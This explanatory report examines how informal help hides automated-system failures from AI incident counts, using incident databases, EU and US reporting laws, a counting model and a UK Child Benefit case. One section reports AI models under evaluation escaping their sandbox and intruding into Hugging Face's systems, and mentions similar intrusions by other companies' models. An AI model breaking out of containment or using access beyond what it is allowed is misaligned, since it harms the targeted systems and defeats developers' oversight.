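# How informal help hides AI failures from incident statistics, and how to count them

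## AI incident statistics and the informal help they leave out

AI incident statistics count the times AI systems have harmed people or come close to it. Researchers and international bodies compile most of them from news stories. A smaller, newer share comes from companies that are legally required to notify a regulator. Operators also publish error rates for their own systems. Both kinds of figure miss failures that somebody repairs before anyone records them, as when a relative lends money, a nurse works around a faulty machine, or a customer tries again until the answer is right. Anyone using an official figure to judge whether a system is safe to keep running needs some idea of how much harm it leaves out for this reason.

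An invented case shows how informal help keeps a failure out of the statistics. A benefits agency runs an automated check that compares claimants' files with tax records. The check matches a woman to the record of someone with the same name who has a job, and her payment stops. Her $900 rent is due the following week, and her sister pays it. The woman calls the agency nine times and spends about six hours on hold. On the ninth call, a clerk spots the mix-up, corrects a date of birth and restarts the payment. The file now shows a change of personal details. The woman has not appealed and nobody has logged an error, so the agency's accuracy figures for the month are the same as if the check had worked.

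The wrong match is a failure, meaning that a system gives a wrong output or decision, or does not do what its operator deployed it to do. The check need not strictly be AI, since a simple rule for comparing two files can do the same damage. A harm is a loss to a person in money, health, time, rights or distress, whoever bears it. Here the sister is $900 short until the woman can pay her back, and the woman has lost six hours and probably some sleep. An incident is a failure or harm that is recognised and counted in a record or database or under a law, and this story contains none. The official error rate is the share of cases that the operator or its regulator publishes as wrong, by its own definition. If the agency counts only the errors its staff log, it records the woman's case as a correct decision.

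The sister's $900 is an informal backstop: help or effort outside the system's designed safeguards that limits the damage of a failure. A failure whose consequences such help has made good, wholly or in part, is an absorbed failure. Informal backstops come in four kinds:

- Charity: a food bank hands out a parcel, or a free adviser writes the letter that restarts a payment.
- Family: relatives and friends lend money, a spare room or their time.
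- Workarounds: staff or users find an unofficial way of getting the task done, and neither report the failure nor repair it.
- Persistence: the person affected tries, calls or appeals again until the system gives the right result.

Designed safeguards are means of correction that the operator or the law provides, such as a right of appeal or a human reviewer who checks decisions before they go out. They usually leave a record that somebody can count. If the woman had appealed and won, a tribunal would have recorded an overturned decision. The distinction between designed safeguards and informal backstops is sometimes unclear, because one correction can depend on both. An appeal is a designed safeguard, but the volunteer who drafts it is an informal backstop, and so is the claimant's persistence in lodging it a third time.

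### Where AI incident counts come from

Statements about the number of AI incidents usually come from two public databases: the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works.

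The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The OECD's definition is stricter because it requires an event or chain of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a listed set of harms. Events that could plausibly lead to an incident are classed separately as hazards. If the agency's check were AI, the first definition would not exclude the case of the woman whose benefit was stopped, and the second might well include it too. Her case is missing from the incident records because of where their entries come from.

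Both databases draw mainly on news. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so two articles about the same event published a week apart may count as two incidents. It also lets through trend stories that describe no single event. Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in articles, court filings and social media posts, usually because they happened to read about a case, and human editors then decide what counts as a discrete incident. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, or 84 per cent.

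At that point the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD monitor had more than six times as many incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on largely the same sources, so editorial rules alone can evidently change a count greatly.

In September 2026, entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1697. One new entry on its home page described an AI medical scribe (software that writes up a consultation) that had invented a claim of drug use about an Australian patient. The entry came from a story by the broadcaster ABC, which quoted the patient. Another new entry, about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, was based on a local television report from October 2022. A rising count can therefore reflect contributors adding old cases as well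 as new harm.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report harm, how often AI systems cause harm per use, and exposure, which is the number of people, decisions or uses in which a failure could have occurred. A harm also has to pass through several stages before it is recorded, and the recorded cases are mostly sudden, dramatic and reported in English. Slow or scattered losses among people with few resources are seldom recorded. For these reasons, Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on harm, even where duplicates inflate them.

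Its worked example estimates how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States seek support. The team found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. They then turned to company figures, mainly OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From these, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in roughly 4 million conversations in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024.

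The three cases involve actual self-harm or death, while the 4 million are bad responses, which count as failures here but did not necessarily cause harm. The estimate also applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and the team rate their confidence in it as medium. Neither number shows how many of those users came to harm, or how many had a parent or friend who noticed in time.

### What the law makes companies report

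News coverage would matter less if operators had to report failures themselves. Four legal duties to report now exist on paper, two in the European Union and one each in California and New York. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

The EU AI Act contains two of the duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable models from the largest developers. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which include those used for credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. Both articles require providers to report "serious incidents". The Act defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that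 protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) said it aims to align this monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident". Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the incidents covered in New York: access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A risk is catastrophic if it involves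 the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An analysis for the California Assembly gives a similar threshold for that state, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion.

The deadlines and publication rules below come from the text of Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, and Wiley's summary for New York.

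| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | No duty to publish | In force and enforceable |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions and widespread infringements | No duty to publish | Formally in force, with hardly any systems to apply to |
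| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Anonymised summary from 2028 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

For the European entries in the last column, Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Providers whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 73 also began to apply on 2 August 2026, but just before that date the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*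 (2026).

The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On a plain reading, providers have almost nothing to report under Article 73 until then. For systems that public authorities already use, the deadline for compliance is 2 August 2030. If the agency in the invented case were European and its check counted as AI, the check could run for over three more years before a duty to report serious incidents applied.

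Publication is the other weak point. Reports under the EU articles go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine them or make them public. The Digital Omnibus does send some to the Commission's AI Office, though only from providers over which the office has exclusive jurisdiction, such as a company whose product runs on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). California exempts incident reports from its public records law and has not yet published its first yearly summary. For now, the legal duties produce no regular public count, so people still quote figures from the news databases.

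### The Hugging Face breach and California's threshold

An event must meet a threshold to count as an incident, and a case in July 2026 tested such a threshold. Models that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Both companies then disclosed the incident publicly.

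Few AI failures have drawn as much attention as this breach. Yet Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, testified at a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The agency also told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. According to KQED, the breach did not qualify because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

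Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same breach was reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. They add that similar breaches may not be reportable in future. The failure thus counted as an incident in the EU but not in California, where, on the state agency's reading, it need not appear in the first yearly summary.

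In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued the company, blaming a lack of safeguards for the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The public knows about the breach because the companies chose to disclose it. Mission Local also reports intrusions by models from Anthropic and Meta that SB 53 did not cover either. As KQED notes, no official can say how often the same thing has happened at companies that did not disclose it.

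The breach shows that limiting an incident's harm also makes it less likely to count, though it isn't an absorbed failure like the sister's case, because defending its own servers is part of Hugging Face's business. SB 53 sets its threshold largely by outcome, meaning deaths, injuries and damage, and the EU's definition of a serious incident works in much the same way. A wrong decision may qualify if the claimant loses her home and falls ill, but the same error probably won't if her sister pays the rent.

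### The missing share and the part that absorption explains

Any official figure raises the questions of what share of the harm it leaves out and how much of that gap is due to absorption rather than ordinary non-reporting.

If a system causes *H* harm events in a year and a record contains *R* of them, the record's capture rate is *R*/*H* and its missing share is 1 − *R*/*H*. The record's publisher knows *R*, but finding *H* takes independent evidence, such as a survey or a review of case files.

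The second question, how much of the gap absorption explains, requires estimating what would have happened without informal help. Absorption accounts for the missing events that would otherwise have been recorded. Ordinary non-reporting accounts for the rest, which would have gone unrecorded anyway because the victim did not recognise the failure, saw no point in complaining or had nowhere to complain to. Suppose a system causes 1,000 harm events and 50 are recorded, so the capture rate is 5 per cent and 950 events are missing. If 300 of the missing events would have surfaced as appeals, evictions or news stories without informal help, absorption explains a little under a third of the gap.

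*H* should include the sister's $900 and the six hours on the phone, because somebody bore those losses. It should leave out harm that a backstop actually prevented. The eviction never took place, so no statistic should include it.

The two parts of the gap require different measures. A simpler complaint form or a wider legal duty to report can reduce ordinary non-reporting, but neither does much to reveal failures that everyone involved regards as settled. Counting those requires asking the people who settled them. Informal help also depends on people's savings, spare rooms and patience. When these run out, recorded incidents will rise even if the system fails no more often than before.

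## Tracing a failure from the event to the statistic

If recorded incidents can rise because people's savings have run out, it matters where informal help removes a failure from the count. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Informal help can keep a harm out of the database at any of them.

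The pass rates of the six filters multiply. If each filter lets through 60 per cent of the failures that reach it (an invented figure), fewer than 5 per cent become database entries. A backstop that halves the pass rate at one filter halves the final count, even if the other five stay the same.

### What informal help does at each filter

Some failures are lost at the detection stage because neither a person nor a monitoring system notices them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. That figure covers only detected incidents. Failures are harder to detect when users keep trying until they succeed. If a chatbot misreads a question three times and gets it right on the fourth, the log shows a completed conversation,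 and software that looks for error codes or abandoned sessions finds nothing wrong.

Attribution means someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. The claimant in the invented benefits case knew her payment had stopped, but not that an automated match had stopped it. An eviction hearing might have revealed this, since a lawyer would have asked how the agency reached its decision. Her sister's money made the question less pressing, and the clerk only corrected a date of birth.

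A harm is recorded only if someone creates a record of it and that record survives. Workarounds remove the most evidence at this stage. If a nurse distrusts an automated dose and calculates it by hand, the chart shows only the correct dose, and outsiders can't reconstruct the case later. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the news-based databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an AI agent used. Developers and deployers can collect all of this about their own systems, so signs of a repaired failure, such as repeated requests or manual corrections, are likely to exist only in their records.

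The record must then pass the disclosure filter, meaning it must reach someone who reports it. Complaining takes time, and a claimant whose rent is paid has less to gain from it. The relative who paid the rent has lost money but is not the agency's client and may have no way to complain.

Operators seldom fill this gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the American-listed companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent. This isn't a general disclosure rate, because the filings exist to inform investors and a company may have acknowledged an incident elsewhere. The AI Incident Database also records public responses from developers and deployers. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had received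 one since that effort began. All these incidents were already public, and a company has even less reason to disclose a failure that a customer's family has resolved privately.

Capture depends on whether a database's contributors or software pick up the report. Richards and colleagues found that the most active contributors to the AI Incident Database are, or have been, its own editors. They work mostly from news. A journalist may write about a family made homeless by an automated error, but probably not about a woman who spent six hours on hold and borrowed $900.

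Finally, the event must fall within the database's scope. Informal help can turn a harm into a near miss, which the AI Incident Database would accept but the OECD would not count as an incident. AIAAIC, a third public repository, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. It defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes failures settled privately.

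Sidhu and colleagues list as unsettled whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuous episode as one incident. Under that rule, an automated check that wrongly stopped 5,000 payments could add one incident to the total, the same as a single wrongful arrest.

### Which harms reach the databases

Mengesha and colleagues sort harms into three groups by how likely a database is to include them:

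| Likelihood of inclusion | Typical harm | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, dramatic, new and plainly due to AI, with a vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victim | A chatbot's shocking answer goes viral; a self-driving car is in a fatal crash that a regulator investigates |
| Moderate | Detectable and on record, but hard to attribute or disclose | Algorithmic bias that emerges through litigation or academic surveys |
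| Low | Slow, subtle, spread thinly or hard to attribute, often affecting marginalised or remote people | A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises certain postcodes until the lender replaces it |

The ranking is a judgement, not based on measured probabilities, but it does show how absorption changes a harm. The sister's loan turns a sudden, serious loss of income into a small private debt, a kind of loss that databases rarely contain.

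*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors. The largest types of individual harm were sexualisation, with 316 incidents, and sexual exploitation, with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. The team warn against concluding that sexualisation is the bigger problem, because dependency and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce a single reportable event. They stress that their frequencies describe the incidents they collected, not how often children come to harm.

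This confirmation is weaker than it may seem, because Jiao and colleagues took their cases from public databases (86 per cent from the OECD monitor) and, like Mengesha and colleagues, infer the bias without measuring it. Their coding scheme has a category for increased workload, but no incident received that code as its individual harm. Coders could assign only one such harm per incident, so an incident coded as an injury to a child could not also be coded for the extra work it caused a parent or teacher.

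### The arithmetic of absorption

A simple formula shows how far informal help can move a count. Let *N* be the number of decisions a system makes and *e* the probability that a decision is wrong, so that *N* · *e* is the number of failures. Divide the failures into three shares that add up to 1: *p*, which the affected people fix by persistence; *b*, which others absorb, such as relatives, charities or staff; and *u*, which nobody absorbs. Each share has its own reporting rate *r*, the probability that someone reports a given failure to anyone who keeps a record. Then:

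recorded incidents = *N* · *e* · (*p* · *r*<sub>p</sub> + *b* · *r*<sub>b</sub> + *u* · *r*<sub>u</sub>)

In this invented example, a system makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent wrong, which gives 20,000 failures. At first, persistence fixes half of them, others absorb 30 per cent (*b* = 0.3) and nobody absorbs the remaining 20 per cent (*u* = 0.2). Then the charities withdraw, so *b* falls to 0.1 and *u* rises to 0.4.

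| Failures | Reporting rate | Number before | Records before | Number after | Records after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by persistence | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Absorbed by others | 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Not absorbed | 10% | 4,000 | 400 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Total | | 20,000 | 660 | 20,000 | 1,020 |

Records rise by 55 per cent although the system makes as many mistakes as before. The count depends on how strong the backstops are as well as how reliable the system is, and changes in the two can cancel out. If the operator cut the error probability from 2 to 1.3 per cent while the charities were withdrawing, there would be about 660 records again, and the count would not show that errors had fallen by more than a third. If the charities returned after the rise, the error probability could climb from 2 to about 3.1 per cent before the count exceeded 1,020.

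The records also overstate how often people go without help. Before the charities withdraw, unabsorbed failures make up 20 per cent of all failures but 61 per cent of records. An analyst who saw only the records would conclude that most people the system fails get no help.

If there were no informal help in this example and people reported failures at the 10 per cent rate for unabsorbed ones, there would be 2,000 records instead of 660. Informal help therefore removes two-thirds of the records that would otherwise exist, but it accounts for only 1,340 of the 19,340 unrecorded failures, or 7 per cent. The rest go unrecorded because even people without help seldom report. The split could be very different with other reporting rates.

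Real cases mix categories that the formula treats as separate. The woman in the benefits case, for example, both borrowed money and kept calling. The formula also treats every report as a record, whereas a public database would lose more cases at the capture and scope stages.

It also holds the reporting rates fixed. This may be the least realistic assumption, since the charities that lend money or hand out food may also help people complain. If they withdrew and the reporting rate for unabsorbed failures fell from 10 to 5.5 per cent as a result, the total would remain at exactly 660, even though twice as many people would be bearing the damage alone.

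### Why a count cannot separate failures from reporting

A count of 660 fits 20,000 failures with an average reporting rate of 3.3 per cent, but it fits 6,600 failures at 10 per cent or 2,000 at 33 per cent equally well. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) sets out the standard statistical model of this problem. Events occur at random with an average number λ, and each has a probability *p* of being reported (a different *p* from the share above), so the average number of reports is λ · *p*. The data contain only the reports, so many rarely reported events are hard to tell from a few frequently reported ones. In the simplest version of the model they are indistinguishable, because the whole distribution of reports depends only on λ · *p*.

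*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), which studies problems that residents report, proves a similar result and adds the time during which an incident can be reported. If complaints arise at a constant rate *c* per day and the problem lasts *T* days, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − exp(−*cT*). With an invented rate of 0.01 per day, a problem that lasts 30 days has a 26 per cent chance of producing a complaint. If a relative's loan ends the problem after three days, the chance is 3 per cent. Help that absorbs a failure can thus lower the reporting rate without changing anyone's willingness to complain, because it shortens the time in which they have something to complain about.

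Collecting more months of data doesn't generally solve the problem. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020), a paper on disease surveillance, found that models with different reporting probabilities can fit the same series almost identically. Background variables alone don't solve it either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) notes that its method cannot automatically determine whether a variable is linked to the events or to their reporting. Suppose recorded benefit errors rise in towns where a food bank has closed. The closure may have exposed existing errors, or the agency may have introduced a worse system in the same towns, and the counts fit both explanations.

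The same paper suggests that it helps to add a set of observations in which reporting is known to be complete. For a benefits system, independent reviewers could check every decision in a random sample, whether or not anyone complained.

### Whether trends survive a stable bias

Mengesha and colleagues have a reply to all this. They accept that absolute counts are unreliable, but argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol". As algebra, this is correct. Write *m* for the average reporting rate, which is the bracket in the formula above. The ratio of records between two years is:

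(*N*<sub>2</sub> · *e*<sub>2</sub> · *m*<sub>2</sub>) / (*N*<sub>1</sub> · *e*<sub>1</sub> · *m*<sub>1</sub>)

If *m* is the same in both years, it cancels out. Dividing the growth in recorded failures by the growth in decisions then gives the change in the error probability, even if only 1 failure in 100 is recorded.

The condition can fail even under a fixed protocol, which keeps sources, definitions and software the same, because *m* also depends on events outside the record-keepers' control. In the worked example, *m* rises from 3.3 to 5.1 per cent when the charities withdraw, although record-keeping has not changed. An analyst who trusted the trend would report a 55 per cent rise in errors even though errors had not risen.

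The bias in news-based counts probably also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, describes two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of coverage probably dominates heavily, but doesn't measure this.

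The most direct test comes from self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while companies reported between 0 and 22 collisions a month to the state. Three of the team also worked on the framework by Mengesha and colleagues.

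The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant. The team then used each source separately to assign every month to a phase of risk, such as rapid expansion. The sources agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, against 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The level of collisions shifted at five points in the mandatory reports, and only two of these shifts appeared in the database.

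The comparison is partly unfair because the two sources cover different crashes. The database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while the state's reports include bumps too minor for newspapers to cover. The database also has so few entries a month that chance alone can obscure a real relationship. Mengesha and colleagues compare whole years, which reduces some of this noise. The test therefore gives reason to require evidence from anyone who assumes that the bias is stable, but it doesn't show that every yearly trend is wrong.

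Aviation safety has dealt with this problem for longer. NASA runs a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents and merges multiple reports of one event into a single incident. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA says these reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

The assumption that reporting is stable is easier to defend where the law requires reports, and Mengesha and colleagues use legally required reports when they can. For self-driving cars, they used federal crash reports, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Informal help has little effect on these numbers, because the company must report a qualifying crash even if nobody complains. No equivalent rule covers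 benefits decisions or chatbot answers, so a trend in their recorded incidents needs separate evidence that people were equally able to absorb failures, and equally likely to report them, in both periods.

### How counts err upward

Some errors inflate a count instead of hiding harm, and the most common of these is probably duplication. The OECD monitor already contains duplicates, and pooling it with other databases adds more. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analyses 9,705 entries from three repositories without removing incidents that appear in more than one. Allmendinger and colleagues removed such duplicates and screened the OECD entries for whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it. This left 6,129 incidents from the OECD monitor, a third fewer than it had listed a few months earlier, partly because incidents also found in the other databases were removed. Even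 data from mandatory reporting contain duplicates, since several companies may each report the same car crash.

Wrong attribution is harder to correct. Richards and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database advises contributors to submit a case if they can make a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Some entries may therefore describe harm that never happened or that had another cause, and the database's editors have little to check a claim against. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes from more than 750 incidents that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. Allmendinger and colleagues had to instruct their screening software not to count spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures as AI unless AI is part of how they work.

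Media attention can inflate a count even when each case is recorded correctly. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a story that described the post as a study and said such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. A news-based monitor could then count that story as new evidence.

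These errors do not make up for absorbed failures, because they mostly add entries about failures that already attract attention. Duplicating all 660 records in the worked example would bring the total to 1,320, still less than 7 per cent of the 20,000 failures. None of the added entries would describe a case that a relative, a charity or the claimant had settled.

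## Reading an official error rate: welfare automation

An operator's own error rate should be more reliable than a count of incidents, because the operator has a file on every case and doesn't need journalists to find the failures. But the operator decides what counts as an error, and it often learns of one only when the person affected objects. Welfare agencies are a good example because auditors, courts and parliamentary committees have re-examined their figures. The welfare systems below match records, average incomes or apply fixed rules, so none is AI in the strict sense, but an agency using AI could publish its error rates in the same way.

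Four questions help to show what a published rate leaves out:

- What counts as an error? An agency may count overpayments, typing mistakes or overturned decisions, and each gives a different rate.
- Who is in the denominator? The same errors can be a tiny share of all claimants and most of the people the system flagged.
- How does the agency classify silence? Staff may treat a person who never replies as guilty, as innocent or as undecided.
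- Who had to act for the error to show? If only a claimant's call or appeal can reveal it, the rate depends on claimants' persistence.

### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. In 2024 HMRC began to look for them in travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The fullest account of what followed is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

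HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which sent back the details of those who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Most of the travel records come from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they include people who booked but never boarded. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could be used to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived.

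The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants and produced 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of them on routine grounds, such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, which cleared another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopped their payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible.

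HMRC changed the process before expanding it in August 2025. It moved the payroll check to the end because experienced staff were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The letter to claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area grew from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions. The Home Office data also covered the previous five years instead of the last 12 months. This last change was unplanned, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

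By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One was a woman whose child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another missed her flight to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

HMRC then stopped opening new enquiries. It brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, and let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026:

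| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, the payroll check came before suspension, so the 527 people it cleared never lost a payment. In the rollout, it came afterwards, and the 5,327 people it cleared had already lost theirs. HMRC therefore suspended 1,411 eligible claimants in the pilot (39 per cent of those it suspended) and 14,156 in the rollout (59 per cent).

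The latest count comes from a letter to Parliament by HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the enquiries and found some 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible.

### One event, several error rates

The best-known official figure for Child Benefit is £270 million a year in fraud and error, or 2 per cent of spending. This figure measures overpayments, so it does not rise when HMRC wrongly cuts off a family, however long the family waits for its money. Marks reported 2 per cent again for 2025–26, when HMRC suspended payments to more than 14,000 eligible claimants.

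HMRC's working figures for the rollout didn't show these suspensions as errors either. Managers tracked the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses prevented, so a family that lost its payment and then proved its case was counted as a compliant claim. HMRC says that its staff made each decision to suspend without automated decision-making. It regards a suspension as a step in an enquiry, but the family's payment stops whatever the step is called.

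The choice of denominator matters even more. Each row of this table describes the same rollout, using figures from the National Audit Office and Marks:

| Group | Size of group | Eligible claimants suspended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families on Child Benefit | 6.9 million | 14,400 | 0.2% |
| Closed enquiries | 23,700 | 14,400 | 61% |
| Enquiries in Northern Ireland | 826 | 744 | 90% |

Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that less than 1 per cent of recipients would be eligible claimants affected by the exercise, and expected them to face a small administrative burden. The first row supports the estimate of numbers. But it is very little help in judging how accurate the travel data are, because HMRC never flagged the vast majority of those 6.9 million families. Someone deciding whether a match justifies stopping a payment needs the second row.

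The third row shows how badly an average can mislead. People in Northern Ireland often fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, so the Home Office recorded their departure but not their return. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. The number of enquiries in Northern Ireland was also wrong for a time. In *Child Benefit*, the minister responsible, Tomlinson (2026), put it at 346 in January, less than half the final count.

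Even the pilot has more than one failure rate. The 61 per cent found ineligible is a share of enquiries, while the 54 per cent in the audit table is a share of matches, including people the payroll check had already cleared. In an earlier letter to Parliament, HMRC put non-compliance at nearly three-quarters of enquiries, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with either audited figure.

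Auditors can also cause confusion. In its press notice, the National Audit Office said that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This figure appears to cover the 8,829 found eligible after an enquiry. It leaves out the 5,327 cleared by the late payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also suspended and who make up more than a third of the wrongful suspensions. A note at the end of the notice gives the fuller figure, 59 per cent of the 23,794 suspended claims.

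### How HMRC classified silence

Claimants had a month to respond to the first letter. If they didn't, HMRC ended their payments. They could then ask for a formal review (a mandatory reconsideration) or appeal. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that about 5,600 enquiries remained open because the claimant had not answered calls or letters and so "is deemed to have left the country".

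The monthly figures Marks later published show how much this rule matters. By the end of December, HMRC had closed 13,800 cases and found about 1,000 of the claimants ineligible. In January and February it closed another 9,500 and found about 8,600 of them ineligible, or 90 per cent. Over those two months, the ineligible share of all closed cases rose from 8 to 41 per cent.

HMRC has a reasonable explanation for at least part of this. People who have emigrated may never see a letter sent to their old address, and those who know they are no longer entitled have little reason to reply. Marks had told the committee in January that he expected the final ineligible share to be between 30 and 50 per cent, so the rise didn't surprise him.

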